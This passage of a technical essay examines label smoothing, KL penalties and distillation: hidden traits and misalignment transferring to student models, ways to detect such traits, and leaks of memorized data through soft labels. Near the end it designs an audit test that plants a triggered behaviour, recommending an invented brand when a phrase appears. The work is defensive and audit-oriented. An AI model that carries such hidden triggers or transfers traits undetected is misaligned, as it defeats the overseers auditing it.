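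These figures may overstate how well the method works. They average the trait over all of training, so a penalty that only delayed the trait would also score well. The French experiment also isn't strictly subliminal, since anyone reading the solutions would notice that they are in French. And Yanagisawa and colleagues couldn't reliably get misalignment to transfer in their models, so they have no result for the trait that matters most.

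Two other groups had less success with KL penalties. When Kitkana and Arora applied the same schedule to the digit experiment, accuracy fell only from 55% to 49%, and the student learned digits faster as the penalty faded. Liu and colleagues compared a KL penalty with a targeted one, which limits the student's movement along a direction they had linked to the trait. The targeted penalty cut misaligned answers from 30% to 6% with almost no loss on the main task. A KL penalty strong enough to match that reduction lowered task accuracy by about 12 points.

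The targeted penalty works only if the developer knows which trait to look for. In *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) try to find an unknown trait by fine-tuning the same base model on several datasets from one teacher and recording how the weights change each time. A trait should change the weights in much the same way every time, while the changes from learning each dataset's skills should vary. So they search for the most consistent direction of change, then amplify it to see how the model's behaviour changes. This recovered animal preferences without labels. The KL penalty's main advantage is that it doesn't require knowing the trait either, although Egan and colleagues write that all earlier defences do. Both the KL penalty and this search require the base model.

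### Soft labels and memorized data

A teacher's soft labels can also reveal training examples that the student never saw. Suppose a linear classifier with 1,000 weights has memorized random yes-or-no labels for 1,800 inputs. A student with the same design receives the teacher's exact logits for 1,440 of those inputs. Each logit is a linear equation in the teacher's weights, so the student has 1,440 equations and can solve for all 1,000 weights. It can then reproduce the labels of the other 360 inputs, although they follow no pattern it could have learned.

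Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) analysed this case in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data* and then tested larger networks. They trained GPT-2, an early language model, to memorize a random class for each of 6,000 number sequences, with 1,000 possible classes. They then trained students on GPT-2's soft labels for some of the sequences, at a temperature of 20. Students trained on 20%, 50% and 80% of the sequences correctly classified 21%, 52% and 65% of the rest, compared with 0.1% for guessing. In the paper's other experiments, low temperatures prevented the leak by making the soft labels almost the same as ordinary labels. Setting the smallest probabilities to zero also reduced the leak.

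The leak therefore seems to depend on the small probabilities that label smoothing pushes towards equality. A teacher that matched its smoothed targets exactly would leak nothing beyond the class, so smoothing the teacher would more plausibly protect against leaks here than in the other cases discussed. But Behrens and Zdeborová did not test regularization, and real teachers usually don't match their targets exactly.

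Ordinary language-model distillation leaks much less. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) found 1,955 passages that a 12-billion-parameter teacher could continue word for word but a separately trained small model could not. A small student trained on the teacher's logits could continue 18 of them, and one trained on the teacher's text could continue 50. Higher distillation temperatures reduced memorization, the opposite of what Behrens and Zdeborová found, but the two results concern different things. Borkar and colleagues' student was much smaller than its teacher and trained on the same passages, so they measured exact recall of text it had seen. Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues had already concluded in *Students Parrot Their Teachers* that distillation alone gives training data only limited privacy.

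Label smoothing weakened privacy against a different attack. In *Be Careful What You Smooth For*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2023) used an image generator to search for faces that a face-recognition network confidently assigned to a particular person. On a set of 1,000 celebrities, smoothing with α = 0.1 raised the network's accuracy from 87% to 95%. But a separate network then recognized 93% of the reconstructed faces as the right person, up from 82% without smoothing. With α = −0.05, which penalizes any probability on wrong classes, that share fell to 26% and accuracy fell to 84%.

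Struppek and colleagues suggest that a smoothed network is highly confident only near its training examples, so an attacker who searches for high-confidence inputs ends up close to those examples. The smoothed network's better accuracy may also have helped the attacker. Either way, a network can lose detail about how its classes resemble each other and still reveal more about what each class looks like.

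### Choosing by purpose

The table sets out a reasonable choice for each purpose. It assumes that the developer can afford to store several versions of a model.

| Purpose | What to regularize | What to keep | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best accuracy | Smooth the labels if this raises validation accuracy | An unregularized checkpoint and a record of α | A second training run, and less reliable confidence |
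| A teacher for later students | Nothing; if the teacher is already smoothed, distil at T = 1 | An unregularized checkpoint, the base model and a record of α | Sometimes a less accurate teacher |
| Reliable abstention | Nothing during training; calibrate afterwards | Full logits and a set of labelled examples | Any accuracy that smoothing would have added |
| Auditability | Use a KL penalty and avoid token smoothing | The base and reference models, a checkpoint from each stage, full logits, and a record of α and β | Storage, and secure access for auditors |
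| Protection against copying | Reduce within-class variation in the public version only | An unmodified version for internal use | Less information for users and outside auditors |

Smoothing improves accuracy by from a few tenths of a point on ImageNet to eight points in the face-recognition experiment, so it is worth testing on the developer's own data. A smoothed teacher is seldom a serious mistake, since its students did about as well as other students on ImageNet and bird photographs at T = 1. An unregularized teacher gives the developer more usable temperatures for distillation and may be safer when the students will have little data.

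If a developer has already trained a classifier with label smoothing and needs it to abstain when unsure, logit normalization can restore most of the confidence ranking. A KL penalty does little harm to auditing as long as the developer keeps the reference model, because the developer can then compare the trained model with it directly. Without a record of α and β, an auditor can't calculate the regularizer's effect.

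Ordinary label smoothing is too weak to prevent copying. Deliberately making the teacher hard to distil is more effective but less tested. Hiding the logits doesn't prevent copying either. In Borkar and colleagues' work, a student that learned only from the teacher's text scored 57% on a word-prediction test, against 52% for a model of the same size trained on the original data. Hiding the logits also makes the model harder to audit, but a developer can reduce this problem by giving selected auditors private access to the full logits.

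Checkpoints take much less storage than logits. At two bytes per number, a model with seven billion parameters takes 14 gigabytes, while its full logits for a billion tokens, with a vocabulary of 100,000, would take 200 terabytes. Anyone with the checkpoint and the text can also recompute the logits. For an aligned language model, the base model already exists, so keeping it requires only storage. An image classifier trained with smoothing from the start has no unregularized version, so making one requires a second training run.

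### Calibrating after training

A developer who wants trustworthy confidence scores can use temperature scaling after training instead of regularizing during it. If the best temperature T is 1.5, the model divides its logits by 1.5 only when it reports probabilities to users, so student models and auditors can still have the original logits. The developer can fit a new T when the model's use changes, but changing α means training again.

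With two possible answers, temperature scaling leaves the ranking of questions by confidence exactly as it was, so it can't damage a good ranking or repair a poor one. (With more answers, the order can shift.)

Temperature scaling's main drawback is that it adjusts only one number, which can't correct every kind of error. It removed about half of the calibration error in Xiao and colleagues' tests. Smoothing during instruction tuning removed a larger share in some of Huang and colleagues' tests, which used other models. Temperature scaling also needs labelled examples that resemble real use, and it doesn't bring the accuracy gains that smoothing sometimes does. For most purposes it is still the better first step, because it takes little compute and is completely reversible. Smoothing during instruction tuning makes sense if the calibration error remains large and the developer has checked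 that right answers still rank above wrong ones.

### A test with matched copies

Developers could measure how smoothing affects their own models by training copies that differ only in α. Struppek and colleagues did this in their privacy experiments, keeping the data, settings and random seeds the same. For an instruction-tuned language model, a developer could fine-tune one base model with α = 0, 0.05 and 0.1, using three random seeds for each value. A second set of nine copies would also learn a planted behaviour, such as recommending an invented fertilizer brand whenever a prompt contains a particular phrase. Because the first set has no planted behaviour, the developer could use it to measure how often an audit raises a false alarm.

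The developer would then train students from the nine clean copies at temperatures of 1, 2 and 4. Because smoothing makes a teacher's outputs softer, the unsmoothed teacher's students should also train at temperatures that give its outputs the same average entropy as the smoothed teachers' outputs. To make the test more sensitive, the developer would also train one set of students on only a small part of the data and another with label smoothing and no teacher. The second set would show whether the smoothed teachers add anything beyond label smoothing alone.

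The developer would measure ranking by computing AUROC and the error rate among the most confident answers, first using the top probability as the confidence score and then using a score based on all the logits. To measure detection, an auditor who doesn't know which copies have the planted behaviour would look for it with one method that uses log-probabilities and another that uses only sampled text.

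| Measurement | Result for erasure | Result against erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Student scores | Students of smoothed teachers do worse even at equal softness, and worse at α = 0.1 than at 0.05 | The gap disappears at equal softness or at each teacher's best temperature |
| Ranking of right over wrong answers | Smoothed copies rank worse even with a score based on all the logits | That score closes the gap |
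| Planted behaviour | The log-probability method misses it in smoothed copies even after correcting for α, while sampling finds it equally often in all copies | Correcting for α restores detection |

If developers see a result from the middle column, they should train probes on the hidden layers of the smoothed and unsmoothed copies to check whether information was lost only in the logits.

Several things could mislead the developer. Smoothing may change how well the copies learn the planted behaviour, so the developer should first use the trigger phrase to check that they all show it equally often. When the trigger is absent, the behaviour's first token should have a probability well below α/K in the unsmoothed copies, because smoothing barely changes the probabilities of more likely tokens. A smoothed teacher may also be more accurate, which could hide a loss of detail, so the developer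 should compare student scores with teacher scores.

Three seeds may be too few to detect a small effect. If students' scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 points across seeds, the difference between two three-seed averages has a standard error of 0.16 points. The gap of about half a point that remained in the bird experiments at equal softness would then be about three standard errors, which is only just convincing with so few runs.

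The developer could also use the same copies to test directly whether smoothing the teacher blocks subliminal learning. The developer would instruct each clean copy to prefer an animal, have it write number sequences, and use LoRA to fine-tune fresh copies of that same model on the sequences. One group of students should train on sampled numbers and another on the teacher's full distribution, because smoothing might block the trait in only one group.
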